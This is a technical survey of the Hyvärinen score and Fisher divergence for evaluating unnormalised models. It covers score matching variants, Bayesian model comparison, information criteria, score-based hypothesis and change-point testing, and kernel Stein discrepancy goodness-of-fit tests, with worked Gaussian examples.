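A scoring rule S(x, q) penalises a predicted distribution q when the outcome is x. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, call a rule proper if, when outcomes come from p, no prediction has a lower average penalty than p itself. A familiar example is −log q(x), whose average penalty exceeds the minimum by the KL divergence. For the Hyvärinen score, the excess is the Fisher divergence, which is never negative, so this rule is also proper. The average energy is not a proper score, because subtracting a constant from the energy lowers it without changing q.

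The Hyvärinen score is also local, meaning that it uses only the density and its derivatives at the observed x. Dawid and Musio cite a theorem by Parry and colleagues that, for outcomes on an interval of the real line, every proper local rule is a combination of −log q(x) and a rule that doesn't change when q is multiplied by a constant. The Hyvärinen score is the simplest rule with this invariance.

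Because J(p) is the same for every model, the difference between two models' held-out averages estimates the difference between their Fisher divergences. A single average is hard to interpret on its own, because a perfect model scores −J(p) and J(p) is unknown for real data. Likelihood has the same problem, since the entropy of real data is also unknown.

### Two measures, two rankings

The bell curve N(μ, σ²), with mean μ and variance σ², has the Hyvärinen score ((x − μ)² − 2σ²)/σ⁴. Suppose the data follow N(0, 1).

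| Model | Average Hyvärinen score | Fisher divergence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: N(0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A: N(0.78, 1) | −0.392 | 0.608 | 0.304 |
| B: N(0, 4) | −0.4375 | 0.5625 | 0.318 |
| C: N(0, 1/4) | 8 | 9 | 0.807 |

Model A is better by KL divergence, but model B is better by Fisher divergence. The data's score is −x. A's score differs from it by 0.78 everywhere, whereas B's score, −x/4, is close to it near zero, where most of the data are.

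The variances of B and C are both off by a factor of four, but C's Fisher divergence is 16 times as large as B's. C's score is −4x, so its error is 3x, while B's is 0.75x. Widening the model can never push the Fisher divergence above 1, because the score of a very broad model is close to zero everywhere. A normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of a million has a Fisher divergence just under 1, lower than the 1.21 of N(1.1, 1), even though its KL divergence is 13.3 and that of N(1.1, 1) is only 0.605. An evaluator who relies on the Hyvärinen score alone could therefore prefer an extremely broad model to a slightly shifted one.

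Lyu found an exact relation between the two measures. Add Gaussian noise of variance t to both the data and the model, and call the results pₜ and qₜ. Then

d/dt KL(pₜ‖qₜ) = −½ F(pₜ‖qₜ)

The Fisher divergence is thus twice the rate at which the KL divergence falls as noise is added. B's KL divergence starts larger but falls more slowly, at a rate of 0.281 compared with 0.304 for A. Lyu concludes that minimising the Fisher divergence favours models whose fit is stable under small amounts of noise, and suggests that this may make the method more robust to noisy training data.

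Sometimes the Fisher divergence is the right measure to use. *Optimal convex M-estimation via score matching* (Feng, Kao and colleagues, 2024) studies linear regression with an unknown error distribution, using only convex loss functions, which are easy to minimise. Under this restriction, the most precise estimates come from approximating the error distribution as closely as possible in Fisher divergence. The closest approximation in KL divergence is usually different and can give considerably less precise estimates.

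### Units and empty regions

Multiplying every coordinate of the data by c divides the Fisher divergence by c² but leaves the KL divergence unchanged. This doesn't affect how models rank, but rescaling coordinates by different factors can. For example, if the data are two-dimensional with mean zero and unit variances, a model whose only error is 0.6 in the mean of the first coordinate has a Fisher divergence of 0.36, and one whose only error is 0.5 in the mean of the second has a Fisher divergence of 0.25. If the first coordinate is recorded in units half as large, its values double and the first model's divergence drops to 0.09, which reverses the ranking. A published Hyvärinen score is therefore meaningful only for the particular way the data were prepared.

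The average also covers only places where data occur. Wedenig and Peharz (2026) point out in *Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling* that classical score matching leaves low-density regions unconstrained, which causes errors in samplers that pass through them. A model can have an excellent held-out Hyvärinen score and still be badly wrong in these regions, including about the relative weights of separate clusters (discussed in a later section). Wedenig and Peharz keep the data's score as the target but average the squared error over much noisier points, which lie further out. This requires smoothing the data slightly, and they built the method for training. Using it for evaluation would mean comparing the model with a smoothed copy of a finite dataset, whose score far from the data depends on the few nearest examples.

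### The trouble with second derivatives

Automatic differentiation gives all the first derivatives of an energy in one backward pass, but an exact Laplacian takes roughly one more pass per coordinate. A small digit image needs about 784 extra passes, and a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels needs about 12,288. Song and Kingma report that this has limited the exact formula to relatively simple energies.

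Second derivatives also magnify small irregularities. Suppose a model is perfect except for a ripple of 0.001 · sin(100x) in its log-density. The ripple raises the KL divergence by about 0.00000025 and the Fisher divergence by about 0.005. The Hyvärinen score, however, swings by up to 20 in either direction from one data point to the next, so its average over a modest test set is mostly noise. (A later section describes an experiment in which this kind of objective failed to track likelihood during training.)

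Sliced score matching, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces the computation by estimating the Laplacian with random vectors, like Hutchinson's estimator for diffusion models. Each vector takes only one extra pass. The method does not solve the problem of ripples, and it adds noise when the matrix of second derivatives has large off-diagonal entries.

Denoising score matching avoids second derivatives altogether. The evaluator adds noise to each data point, x̃ = x + σz with z a standard Gaussian vector, and averages

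‖∇ log q(x̃) + z/σ‖²

Up to a constant, the average is the Fisher divergence between the *noisy* data and the model. Song and Kingma note that adding noise makes the method usable for digital images, whose whole-number pixel values have no smooth density. However, it also favours models that are too broad. With noise of variance 1, data from N(0, 1) become N(0, 2). The exact model N(0, 1) then has a divergence of 0.5, while model B, with variance 4, has 0.125.

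Reducing the noise to σ = 0.1 makes this bias negligible but lets z/σ dominate. When we test models A and B on the same noisy points, the difference between their values has a standard deviation of about 22 per point. For the exact Hyvärinen score it is about 2, so the denoising version needs over 100 times as many points for the same precision. Song and Kingma describe a remedy by Wang and colleagues that removes most of the extra variation by subtracting a quantity that averages zero but rises and falls with the noise.

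### Bayesian model comparison

Bayesian statisticians took up the Hyvärinen score to deal with a different unknown constant, the scale of an improper prior. They usually compare two models by the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that the models assign to the data after averaging over their priors. An improper prior, such as one that is flat over the whole real line, has no finite total, so its scale is arbitrary, which makes the Bayes factor arbitrary too. Priors that are proper but very broad cause nearly the same problem. *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score* (Shao, Jacob and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of normally distributed data with an unknown mean and a normal prior on that mean. Once the prior is broad, making it 1,000 times broader hardly changes the model's predictions after the first observation, but it lowers the log-probability of the data by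 about log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The effect on the Hyvärinen score levels off as the prior broadens.

Dawid and Musio proposed the replacement and found that its results depend on how it is applied. Scoring the whole dataset as one large observation is simple, but it can keep selecting the wrong model no matter how much data there is. For linear models with known noise, it amounts to the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a model for each parameter. If the data come from N(0, 1) and the rival model is N(θ, 1) with θ unknown, this method picks the needlessly complex rival about 16% of the time at any sample size.

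Alternatively, we can score each observation under the prediction made from the earlier ones and add up the scores. If the simple model is true, its expected lead now grows like log n, and if θ is not zero, the rival's lead grows like nθ². For log-likelihood, the two procedures always give the same total because the log of a product is a sum. For the Hyvärinen score, the totals can differ, and the sequential total also depends on the order of the data.

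Shao and colleagues estimated the sequential score for models with no closed formula by keeping a weighted population of parameter values and updating it with each observation. They proved that, under strong conditions, the method eventually selects the model with the smaller Fisher divergence. Their simulations used 1,000 observations to compare a model with unknown mean and variance 1 with a model with mean 0 and unknown variance. When only one model was correct, both the Bayes factor and the Hyvärinen score selected it.

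When the data came from N(4, 3), both models were wrong and the two criteria favoured different ones. The best version of the first model is N(4, 1), which has the right mean but is too narrow, and the best version of the second is N(0, 19), whose mean is off by four. The first has the lower KL divergence (0.45 against 0.92), but the second has the lower Fisher divergence (0.28 against 1.33), so the Hyvärinen score favoured the second. Shao and colleagues also report that estimates of the Hyvärinen score tend to be noisier than those of the log-probability for the same amount of computation.

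Critics made two further objections. *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio* (2015) argues that abandoning the likelihood gives up the coherence of Bayesian inference. A log Bayes factor of 3 multiplies the odds between two models by about 20, but a difference of 3 in Hyvärinen score has no such interpretation. *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"* calls the choice of this rule arbitrary. In *Rejoinder to "Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules"*, Dawid and Musio (2015) accept that many other rules would also remove the constant. They advise anyone facing a specific decision to use the scoring rule it implies.

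### Information criteria

A model's Hyvärinen score on its own training data is too good, but small datasets leave little to hold out. Matsuda, Uehara and Hyvärinen (2019), in *Information Criteria for Non-normalized Models*, derived a correction analogous to AIC. For N data points, their score matching information criterion is

SMIC = N · (average training score) + tr(I J⁻¹)

I is the covariance across data points of the gradient of S with respect to the parameters, and J is the average matrix of second derivatives of S with respect to the parameters. NCIC is a companion criterion for noise-contrastive estimation.

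The main test was to recover which of three variables depend directly on each other. The true model had one strong link, one link of adjustable strength, and no link between the remaining pair. For ordinary Gaussian data, where AIC is available, SMIC matched it almost exactly. With 100 observations and the adjustable link at its weakest, SMIC found that link in about 79% of 1,000 runs, AIC in about 78%, and NCIC in only about half.

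Matsuda and colleagues then restricted the variables to positive values, which makes Z intractable. With 1,000 observations, SMIC detected the strong link in 99% of runs and the weak one in 62%, but falsely detected the non-existent link in 18%. With 100 observations the figures were 62%, 36% and 30%, so it barely distinguished a weak link from none. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits the model once for every data point, detected all three less often, at 51%, 24% and 18%.

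They also applied the criteria to real data. In 487 measurements of the activity of 40 genes, SMIC favoured a Gaussian model of the logarithms over a Gaussian restricted to positive values. For 50,000 small photograph patches, NCIC selected a model with 118 filters. That model's energy is a sum of absolute values, so it has the kinks that make Hyvärinen scores meaningless.

SMIC is mostly unusable for deep networks because its derivation requires J to be invertible, and many settings of a network's weights usually give the same function. Matsuda and colleagues leave the choice of network architectures to future work, so the plain average on held-out data is the safer figure for a neural energy.

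### Replacing the likelihood ratio

The standard test of whether data came from a null model q₀ or an alternative q₁ sums log q₁(x) − log q₀(x) over the data and rejects q₀ if the total exceeds a threshold. This likelihood-ratio test has the highest power of any test at the same level. Without the normalising constants, each term is off by the same unknown amount, log Z₁ − log Z₀. This shifts the total but doesn't change how datasets rank as evidence against q₀, so an analyst who can simulate from q₀ can set the threshold by simulation without losing power. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (2026) develops this approach. It uses simulations from the null to rescale the unnormalised ratio into an e-value, a statistic that averages at most 1 under the null and so exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time when the null is true.

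In *Score-Based Hypothesis Testing for Unnormalized Models* (2022), Wu, Diao and colleagues avoid the constants by summing S(x, q₀) − S(x, q₁) instead. The average term is −F(q₀‖q₁) if the null is true and +F(q₁‖q₀) if the alternative is, so zero separates the two cases. They also derive the statistic's large-sample distribution, which an analyst can use to set a threshold. *Large Deviation Analysis of Score-based Hypothesis Testing* (2024) adds bounds on both kinds of error, with exact decay rates for two fully specified models.

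*Score based Hypothesis Testing* (2023), a summary of the method, reports how well it detects attacks in network traffic. The measure is the probability that the test rates an attack as more suspicious than normal traffic, so guessing would give 0.5. With a single observation, the probability was 0.921 for one type of attack ("portsweep") and 0.645 for another ("warezclient"). With ten observations, these rose to 1.000 and 0.928.

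Avoiding the normalising constants can greatly reduce statistical power. Suppose two independent measurements have variances of 1 and 0.01, and the alternative raises their means by 1 and 0.01. The first mean moves by one standard deviation and the second by a tenth of one, so nearly all the evidence is in the first measurement. But the Hyvärinen difference gives the second measurement 100 times the weight of the first, because its score is much steeper. The Hyvärinen difference therefore needs about 25 times as many observations as the likelihood ratio to separate the two models equally well.

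Moushegian, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection*, reduce this loss by multiplying the scores by a matrix before comparing them. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, multiplying by the square root of the covariance matrix makes the statistic equal to the log-likelihood ratio. For other models, they train a neural network to output a matrix for each x. They simulated three pairs of models, chosen because the plain score test does badly on them. The trained version nearly matched the likelihood ratio on Gaussians and on a type of Boltzmann machine, and beat the plain score test on a model with fourth-power energies. But training the network requires averages over both models, and anyone who has samples from the null could instead use them to calibrate the unnormalised likelihood ratio.

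The score-based approach is better justified for detecting a change in a stream of data. The standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of log-likelihood ratios, resets it to zero whenever it goes negative, and signals a change when it passes a threshold. This works only if the total tends to fall before the change and rise afterwards, and an unknown constant in every term can destroy that pattern. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) replaces the log-likelihood ratios with differences of Hyvärinen scores, which can be computed without the constant and are negative on average before the change and positive afterwards.

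Suppose a stream changes from N(0, 1) to N(0.78, 1), and the analyst allows one false alarm per 10,000 observations on average. If each observation contributes half the difference in Hyvärinen scores, Moushegian and colleagues' formulas give a threshold of log 10,000 ≈ 9.2. After the change the total rises by 0.304 per observation, so the alarm takes about 30 observations. In this case the statistic equals the log-likelihood ratio. For other models, the analyst must first use data from before the change to rescale the terms, so that the guarantee on false alarms still holds. *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals* (2025) extends the method to several streams and to identifying which of them has changed.

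## Stein's identity and the kernel Stein discrepancy

The Hyvärinen score can rank models, but it can't show whether any of them fits, because nobody knows what a perfect model would score on real data. A goodness-of-fit test needs a statistic whose average under a correct model is known in advance. Stein's identity provides infinitely many such statistics. Each averages zero when the data come from the model, and computing it requires the model's score function but not Z. Charles Stein introduced the identity in 1972 to study how closely sums of random variables follow a bell curve.

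### Stein's identity

In one dimension, let f be a smooth function and let s_q = (log q)′ be the model's score. Since s_q = q′/q,

∫ q(x) · [f′(x) + f(x)s_q(x)] dx = ∫ [q f′ + f q′] dx = ∫ (fq)′ dx = 0

The last integral is the difference between the values of fq at the two ends of the line, which is zero if fq vanishes there.

For the standard bell curve, s_q(x) = −x, so f′(x) − x·f(x) averages to zero. Setting f = 1 gives a mean of 0, f = x gives an average of 1 for x², and f = x³ gives an average of 3 for x⁴. We can therefore use each f, called a critic, to check one property of the model against the data.

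If the data come from another distribution p, we can subtract p's own identity from the average, which leaves

average over p of [f′ + f s_q] = average over p of f · (s_q − s_p)

A critic f measures the error in the model's score, weighted by f. For data from N(0, 1), the score of model A from the previous section, N(0.78, 1), is off by 0.78 everywhere, and the score of model B, N(0, 4), is off by 0.75x. The critic f = 1 gives 0.78 for A and 0 for B, while f = x gives 0 for A and 0.75 for B, so a test using only one of these critics would fail to detect one of the wrong models. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*, point out that an earlier test by Fan and colleagues has this weakness, because it checks only whether the model's score averages zero.

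In d dimensions the critic is a vector-valued function, and the quantity to average is

(T_q f)(x) = f(x) · ∇ log q(x) + ∇ · f(x)

where ∇ · f is the divergence. T_q is the Langevin Stein operator, and its name comes from Langevin sampling. If a crowd of points already follows q, then Langevin sampling with infinitely small steps leaves its distribution unchanged, so the crowd's average of any smooth function h stays constant. The rate of change of that average is the average of ∇h · ∇ log q + Δh, which must be zero. This is Stein's identity with f = ∇h.

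Stein's identity can fail when the distribution has a boundary, so boundaries matter here as they do for the Hyvärinen score. For waiting times with density exp(−x) on x > 0, the average of f′ − f is −f(0), so the identity holds only for critics f that are zero at the boundary. One remedy is to multiply every critic by a fixed function g that is zero there. Xu (2022), in *Standardisation-function Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, shows that many published Stein operators differ only in their choice of g, and that this choice can considerably change the power of a test.

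### The largest violation over a set of critics

The Stein discrepancy avoids relying on one critic by taking the worst case over a set F:

S(p, q) = sup over f in F of [average over p of (T_q f)(x)]

The set must limit the size of its critics, because doubling f doubles the violation. If the only limit is that ‖f‖² averages at most 1 over the data distribution, the best critic is proportional to s_q − s_p, and the discrepancy is the square root of the Fisher divergence. This set is too large to search with a finite sample, because a critic could be tiny at every data point and still have an arbitrarily steep slope there. The violation measured on the sample would then have no upper limit.

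The critics therefore have to be smooth. In 2015 Gorham and Mackey limited the size, slope and change in slope of f at the sample points, and found the worst critic by solving one linear program for each dimension. The approach below needs no optimisation. *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels* (Gorham and Mackey, 2017) compared the two methods in four dimensions and found this approach 10 to 1,000 times faster.

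### A closed formula from a kernel

The functions in a kernel's space are weighted sums such as f = Σᵢ wᵢ k(xᵢ, ·), and limits of such sums. The squared size of f is Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The space has an inner product ⟨f, g⟩ with a convenient property: the inner product of f with k(x, ·) is the value f(x), and its inner product with ∂ₓk(x, ·) is the slope f′(x). In one dimension the violation is therefore

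average over p of [f(x)s_q(x) + f′(x)] = ⟨f, b⟩, where b = average over p of [s_q(x)k(x, ·) + ∂ₓk(x, ·)]

Among functions of size at most 1, the one with the largest inner product with b is b itself, rescaled to size 1, and the maximum is the size of b. That maximum is the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD). Multiplying out ⟨b, b⟩ turns its square into an average over pairs of independent data points x and y:

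KSD² = average of h_q(x, y)

h_q(x, y) = s_q(x)·s_q(y) k(x, y) + s_q(x)·∇_y k(x, y) + s_q(y)·∇ₓ k(x, y) + Σᵢ ∂²k(x, y)/∂xᵢ∂yᵢ

Liu, Lee and Jordan published this test in 2016. Chwialkowski, Strathmann and Gretton (2016) developed it independently and published it at the same conference, in *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit*. The function h_q, called the Stein kernel, comes from applying the Stein operator to k once in each argument.

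The first term is positive when the model's scores at x and y point in similar directions. A sample whose points lie on one side of a peak has many such pairs.

The second and third terms are each the dot product of the score at one point and the kernel's gradient with respect to the other point. With a Gaussian kernel of width ℓ, they add up to (s_q(x) − s_q(y))·(x − y) k(x, y)/ℓ². This sum is negative if moving both points along their scores would bring them closer together, as it would around a single peak.

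The fourth term doesn't involve the model. With the Gaussian kernel it is (d/ℓ² − ‖x − y‖²/ℓ⁴) k(x, y), which is positive for close pairs and so penalises bunching. Without this term, a sample with every point at the model's peak would have a KSD of zero, because the score is zero there.

For the model N(0, 1) and the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), the four terms simplify to

h_q(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2) · (xy + 1 − 2(x − y)²)

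| Sample | First term | Second term | Third term | Fourth term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1.213 | 0.607 | −1.213 | 0 | 0.607 |
| {−1, 1} | −0.135 | −0.271 | −0.271 | −0.406 | −1.083 |

The sample {1, 2} lies entirely to the right of the model's centre and gets a positive value, while the balanced sample {−1, 1} gets a negative one. KSD² can't be negative, because it is a squared norm, but these values are unbiased estimates of it computed from pairs of different points. If the data come from the model, the estimates average zero over repeated samples, so some must be negative.

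If we also pair each point with itself and divide by n² instead of n(n − 1), the estimate is never negative. In this example h_q(x, x) = x² + 1, so the estimates for the two samples are 2.053 and 0.459. This estimate is biased upward, and for n points drawn from the model it averages 2/n instead of zero.

The worst critic, b divided by its size, also has an explicit formula and can show where a model goes wrong. Gorham and Mackey drew 1,000 points from one of two equal, overlapping clusters and tested them against a model that contained both. With the Stein operator applied, the worst critic took large positive values where the sample had too many points, with no points from the other cluster to offset them. The KSD can miss such an error when the clusters are further apart, as a later section explains.

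### Relation to the Fisher divergence and MMD

Applying Stein's identity for p to both arguments of h_q gives another expression for the KSD:

KSD² = average over x, y from p of [δ(x)·δ(y) k(x, y)], where δ = s_q − s_p

We can't compute this from data because s_p is unknown, but it shows what the KSD measures. The Fisher divergence F averages ‖δ(x)‖² at single points, whereas the KSD averages products of score errors at pairs of points, weighted by their similarity. Liu, Lee and Jordan use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that

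KSD² ≤ √(average of k(x, y)²) · F(p‖q)

A Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, so KSD² is at most F. The values below are for data from N(0, 1) and a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

| Model | Fisher divergence | KSD² |
|---|---|---|
| A: N(0.78, 1) | 0.608 | 0.351 |
| B: N(0, 4) | 0.5625 | 0.108 |
| C: N(0, 1/4) | 9 | 1.73 |

Models A and B are close in Fisher divergence, but A's KSD² is more than three times as large. A's score error is the same everywhere, so every pair of points adds to KSD². B's error changes sign at zero, so pairs on opposite sides of zero cancel part of the total.

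This cancellation also makes the KSD insensitive to fine detail. The previous section's model with a tiny ripple in its log-density has a Fisher divergence of about 0.005 but a KSD² below 10^−1,400. This insensitivity is usually desirable, since the ripple barely affects the probabilities. The KSD estimate is also much steadier than the Hyvärinen score, because h_q contains no second derivatives of log q, only first derivatives, which the ripple changes by at most 0.1.

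The KSD is also a special case of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the usual kernel distance between two distributions. For a kernel k, with x and x′ drawn from p and y and y′ from q,

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 · average of k(x, y)

Two-sample tests estimate all three averages and so need samples from the model. If we use the Stein kernel h_q in place of k, then by Stein's identity, h_q(x, y) averages to zero over y drawn from q, for every x. The second and third averages are therefore zero, and the first is KSD². Barp, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Separation and Convergence with Kernel Discrepancies*, prove that the KSD equals the MMD with kernel h_q whenever the KSD is well defined. Unlike an ordinary MMD, the KSD changes if p and q are swapped, because its kernel is built from q.

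### The test

The test statistic is the unbiased estimate, a type of average over pairs that statisticians call a U-statistic:

U = (1/(n(n − 1))) · Σ over i ≠ j of h_q(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If the model is wrong, U converges to the positive value KSD², with fluctuations of order 1/√n. The fluctuations are only of order 1/n under a correct model, because h_q(x, y) then averages to zero over y for every fixed x. In the N(0, 1) example, the standard deviation of U under a correct model is about 1.49/n, or 0.015 for 100 points. If the data's true mean were 0.3, the expected value of U would be 0.052.

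To set a threshold, we need the distribution of U under a correct model. For large n, nU behaves like Σⱼ cⱼ(Zⱼ² − 1), where the Zⱼ are independent standard normal variables and the weights cⱼ depend on both the model and the kernel. This distribution has no closed formula for its 95% point, so both 2016 papers estimate the threshold with a bootstrap. In the version with random signs, the analyst proceeds as follows:

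1. Compute the model's score at each of the n data points.
2. Fill an n by n table with the values h_q(xᵢ, xⱼ), and average the entries off the diagonal to get U.
3. Give each data point a random sign Wᵢ, +1 or −1, and average WᵢWⱼh_q(xᵢ, xⱼ) over the same entries. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
4. Reject the model at the 0.05 level if U exceeds 95% of the values from step 3.

When the model is correct and n is large, the random signs reproduce the distribution of U. When the model is wrong, the entries have a positive average. The signs cancel this average in the bootstrap values, but it remains in U. Instead of using signs, Liu, Lee and Jordan draw n points with replacement from the data and weight each original point by the number of times it was drawn, minus one. Both methods approach the correct level only as n grows.

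Computing the KSD for a neural energy takes only n gradient evaluations, one per data point, but the table has n² entries and each bootstrap round goes through all of them. Gorham and Mackey report that computing the KSD for 50,000 points in 51 dimensions took up to 400 seconds on 16 processor cores, without any bootstrap. The next section covers faster versions, including one whose running time grows linearly with n.

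MCMC output needs a different bootstrap, because neighbouring points in a chain resemble each other. In the wild bootstrap that Chwialkowski and colleagues use, the signs also form a chain, in which each sign is the same as the previous one unless it flips. The probability of a flip, a, is small for MCMC output and 0.5 for independent data.

The choice of a made a large difference in their experiment with correlated samples, which tested whether chains of 1,400 points came from a standard normal distribution. With a = 0.5, the bootstrap values were too low, so the test was likely to reject even chains that targeted the right distribution. With a = 0.02, the test controlled false rejections but had trouble detecting a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. Keeping only every twentieth point and setting a = 0.1 gave a correct level and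 good power. In general, they advise thinning a chain until the correlation between neighbours is below 0.5.

### How well it works

Liu, Lee and Jordan's first experiment used a one-dimensional mixture of five bell curves, where classical tests are available. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew data from the mixture and tested either the true model or a copy with randomly altered means, variances or weights against the data. With 100 data points, the KSD test did about as well as, or better than, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises and chi-squared tests.

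Their second model was a restricted Boltzmann machine with 50 continuous visible units and 10 hidden on-off units. The hidden units have only 1,024 possible states, so a computer can add them all up to get Z and can draw exact samples. This made it possible to compare the KSD test with methods that are normally unavailable. The true model's weights were all +1 or −1, and the wrong models had Gaussian noise added to them. With 100 data points and 1,000 trials:

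- The exact likelihood ratio made the fewest errors, but it had the advantage of knowing the true distribution as well as the model.
- The KSD test came second.
- Annealed importance sampling with 1,000 temperatures separated correct models from wrong ones reasonably well, but less clearly than the KSD.
- A two-sample MMD test on MCMC samples from the model failed completely, because the samples didn't represent the model, even after 1,000 warm-up steps.

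The last result is the best argument for the KSD in this setting. A two-sample test on bad samples rejects a correct model because the sampler is faulty. The KSD test doesn't use model samples, so sampler faults can't cause this error.

Chwialkowski and colleagues compared their test with another MMD test, one that used samples from a fitted regression model of solar activity. They fitted the model to 361 of 402 observations and tested it on the other 41. Over 100 random splits, both methods gave average p-values of about 0.1, but the MMD test needed 10,000 simulated datasets to get there. (A p-value of 0.1 wouldn't reject the model at the usual level, although the fit was visibly poor in places.)

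Chwialkowski and colleagues also tested density models trained on draws from a standard normal distribution, using 500 fresh points each time. One model approximated the log-density with a limited number of random features. The test rarely rejected it when it had 50 or more features. An exact model would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 over repeated tests, but this model's p-values were uneven even with many features. The researchers traced this to over-smoothing in the fitting method, which a single pass-or-fail result would have hidden.

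An experiment revealed a serious weakness in high dimensions. The model was a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and the data came from the same distribution, except that a uniform random number between 0 and 1 was added to the first coordinate. The table gives the power of each test with 500 data points and includes Gorham and Mackey's rerun with a different kernel.

| Test | d = 2 | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 15 | d = 20 | d = 25 |
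|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSD, Gaussian kernel (Chwialkowski and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| KSD, Gaussian kernel (Gorham and Mackey) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| KSD, inverse multiquadric kernel (Gorham and Mackey) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Baringhaus–Henze normality test (Gorham and Mackey) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

At d = 25 the Gaussian-kernel test rejected the wrong model no more often than it should reject a correct one. Doubling the sample to 1,000 points left its power there at 0.05. The inverse multiquadric kernel in the third row is

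k(x, y) = (c² + ‖x − y‖²)^β, with β between −1 and 0

and Gorham and Mackey use c = 1 and β = −1/2. It falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. Two draws from a standard normal in 25 dimensions have an average squared distance of 50. At that distance a Gaussian kernel of width 1 equals about 10^−11, so the pair contributes almost nothing, while the inverse multiquadric kernel equals 0.14. One simple experiment doesn't show that this kernel always keeps its power, but it is a good reason not to use a narrow Gaussian by default.

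### What a value of zero guarantees

A discrepancy separates the model from other distributions if it is zero only when p = q. Chwialkowski and colleagues prove this for the KSD when the kernel's function space is rich enough, as it is for the Gaussian kernel. If the KSD is zero, then b is zero, and in such a space this implies that s_q = s_p wherever there are data. Two densities with the same score everywhere are equal, as explained in the first section.

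The proof assumes that p has a smooth density and that the squared score error has a finite average. Digital images don't meet the first condition, and heavy-tailed data can violate the second. Liu, Lee and Jordan give the example of Cauchy data and a Gaussian model. Barp and colleagues removed most of these restrictions. With standard kernels, the KSD separates the model from every other distribution over which the model's score has a finite average length, even if that distribution has no density. If the score is also continuous and doesn't grow too fast, the KSD separates the model from every other distribution.

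This is the guarantee that matters for a test on independent data, because it means any fixed wrong model has a positive KSD and the test will detect it given enough data. The amount needed can vary enormously, as the table shows.

### What a value near zero guarantees

Real samples never have a KSD of exactly zero, so when the KSD is used to tune a sampler, smaller values should indicate better samples. Gorham and Mackey tuned an approximate sampler whose tolerance setting trades accuracy for speed. Effective sample size, a standard diagnostic that can't detect the inaccuracy this setting introduces, was highest at a tolerance of 0.1, where the sample was far too spread out. The KSD was lowest at 0.01, where the sample looked most like the target.

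Two properties justify this use. One is *convergence detection*, which means that the KSD goes to zero whenever a sequence of samples approaches the model in Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Gorham and Mackey prove this for common kernels when the model's score changes at a limited rate and the score's squared length has a finite average.

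*Convergence control* is the reverse property, that the samples must approach the model if the KSD goes to zero. "Approach" usually refers to weak convergence, where the sample average of every bounded continuous function approaches its average under the model. Convergence control is harder to obtain, and the Gaussian kernel doesn't provide it in three or more dimensions.

A two-point sample shows the problem. Under the model N(0, 1), the sample {10, 20} is absurd. Yet its unbiased estimate with the Gaussian kernel is exp(−50) · (200 + 1 − 200), or about 2 × 10^−22, which looks like a perfect fit. The points are so far apart that the kernel ignores the pair. For the inverse multiquadric kernel with c = 1 and β = −1/2, a formula in *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning* (2023) gives

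h_q(x, y) = s_q(x)·s_q(y)/(1 + r²)^(1/2) + [d + (s_q(x) − s_q(y))·(x − y)]/(1 + r²)^(3/2) − 3r²/(1 + r²)^(5/2)

where r is the distance between x and y. The same sample now gets 19.8.

Including each point's pair with itself would expose {10, 20} even with the Gaussian kernel, because h_q(10, 10) = 101. In three or more dimensions this safeguard fails too. Gorham and Mackey take a standard normal model and scatter n points in a ball of radius 2n^(1/d) log n, keeping every pair at least 2 log n apart. The pairs of different points then contribute practically nothing. For a Gaussian kernel of width 1, a point's pair with itself contributes ‖x‖² + d, so

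KSD² ≲ [4n^(2/d)(log n)² + d]/n

When d is at least 3, this goes to zero as n grows, even though the points spread out without limit. With 1,000 points in ten dimensions, the ball has a radius of about 28, while the model puts nearly all its probability within 6 of the centre. The same failure occurs for any kernel that decays faster than r^−6 in three dimensions, or r^−2.5 in ten.

Critics made from a light-tailed kernel decay faster than the score grows, so f·s_q goes to zero far from the centre and points there have almost no effect on the KSD. The inverse multiquadric kernel decays slowly enough that f·s_q grows without limit for some of its critics. A sample with too many distant points would give such a critic a large average and so could not have a small KSD. The KSD can therefore go to zero only if the samples approach the model.

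The argument requires a dissipativity condition, meaning that the score must point back towards the centre and keep growing with distance. Gorham and Mackey's version covers mixtures of Gaussians with the same covariance, and any model whose energy curves upwards like a bowl outside some bounded region. Barp and colleagues allow scores that grow more slowly than linearly, but the kernel must then decay more slowly.

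The condition excludes heavy-tailed models. The score of a Student's t distribution shrinks to zero far from the centre, and the score of a Laplace distribution is bounded. Gorham and Mackey prove that in any number of dimensions, when the score is bounded, no kernel that decays to zero with distance gives convergence control. A neural energy with a bounded gradient has the same problem unless its developer adds a term such as ‖x‖². Another option is to multiply the critics by a function that grows with distance.

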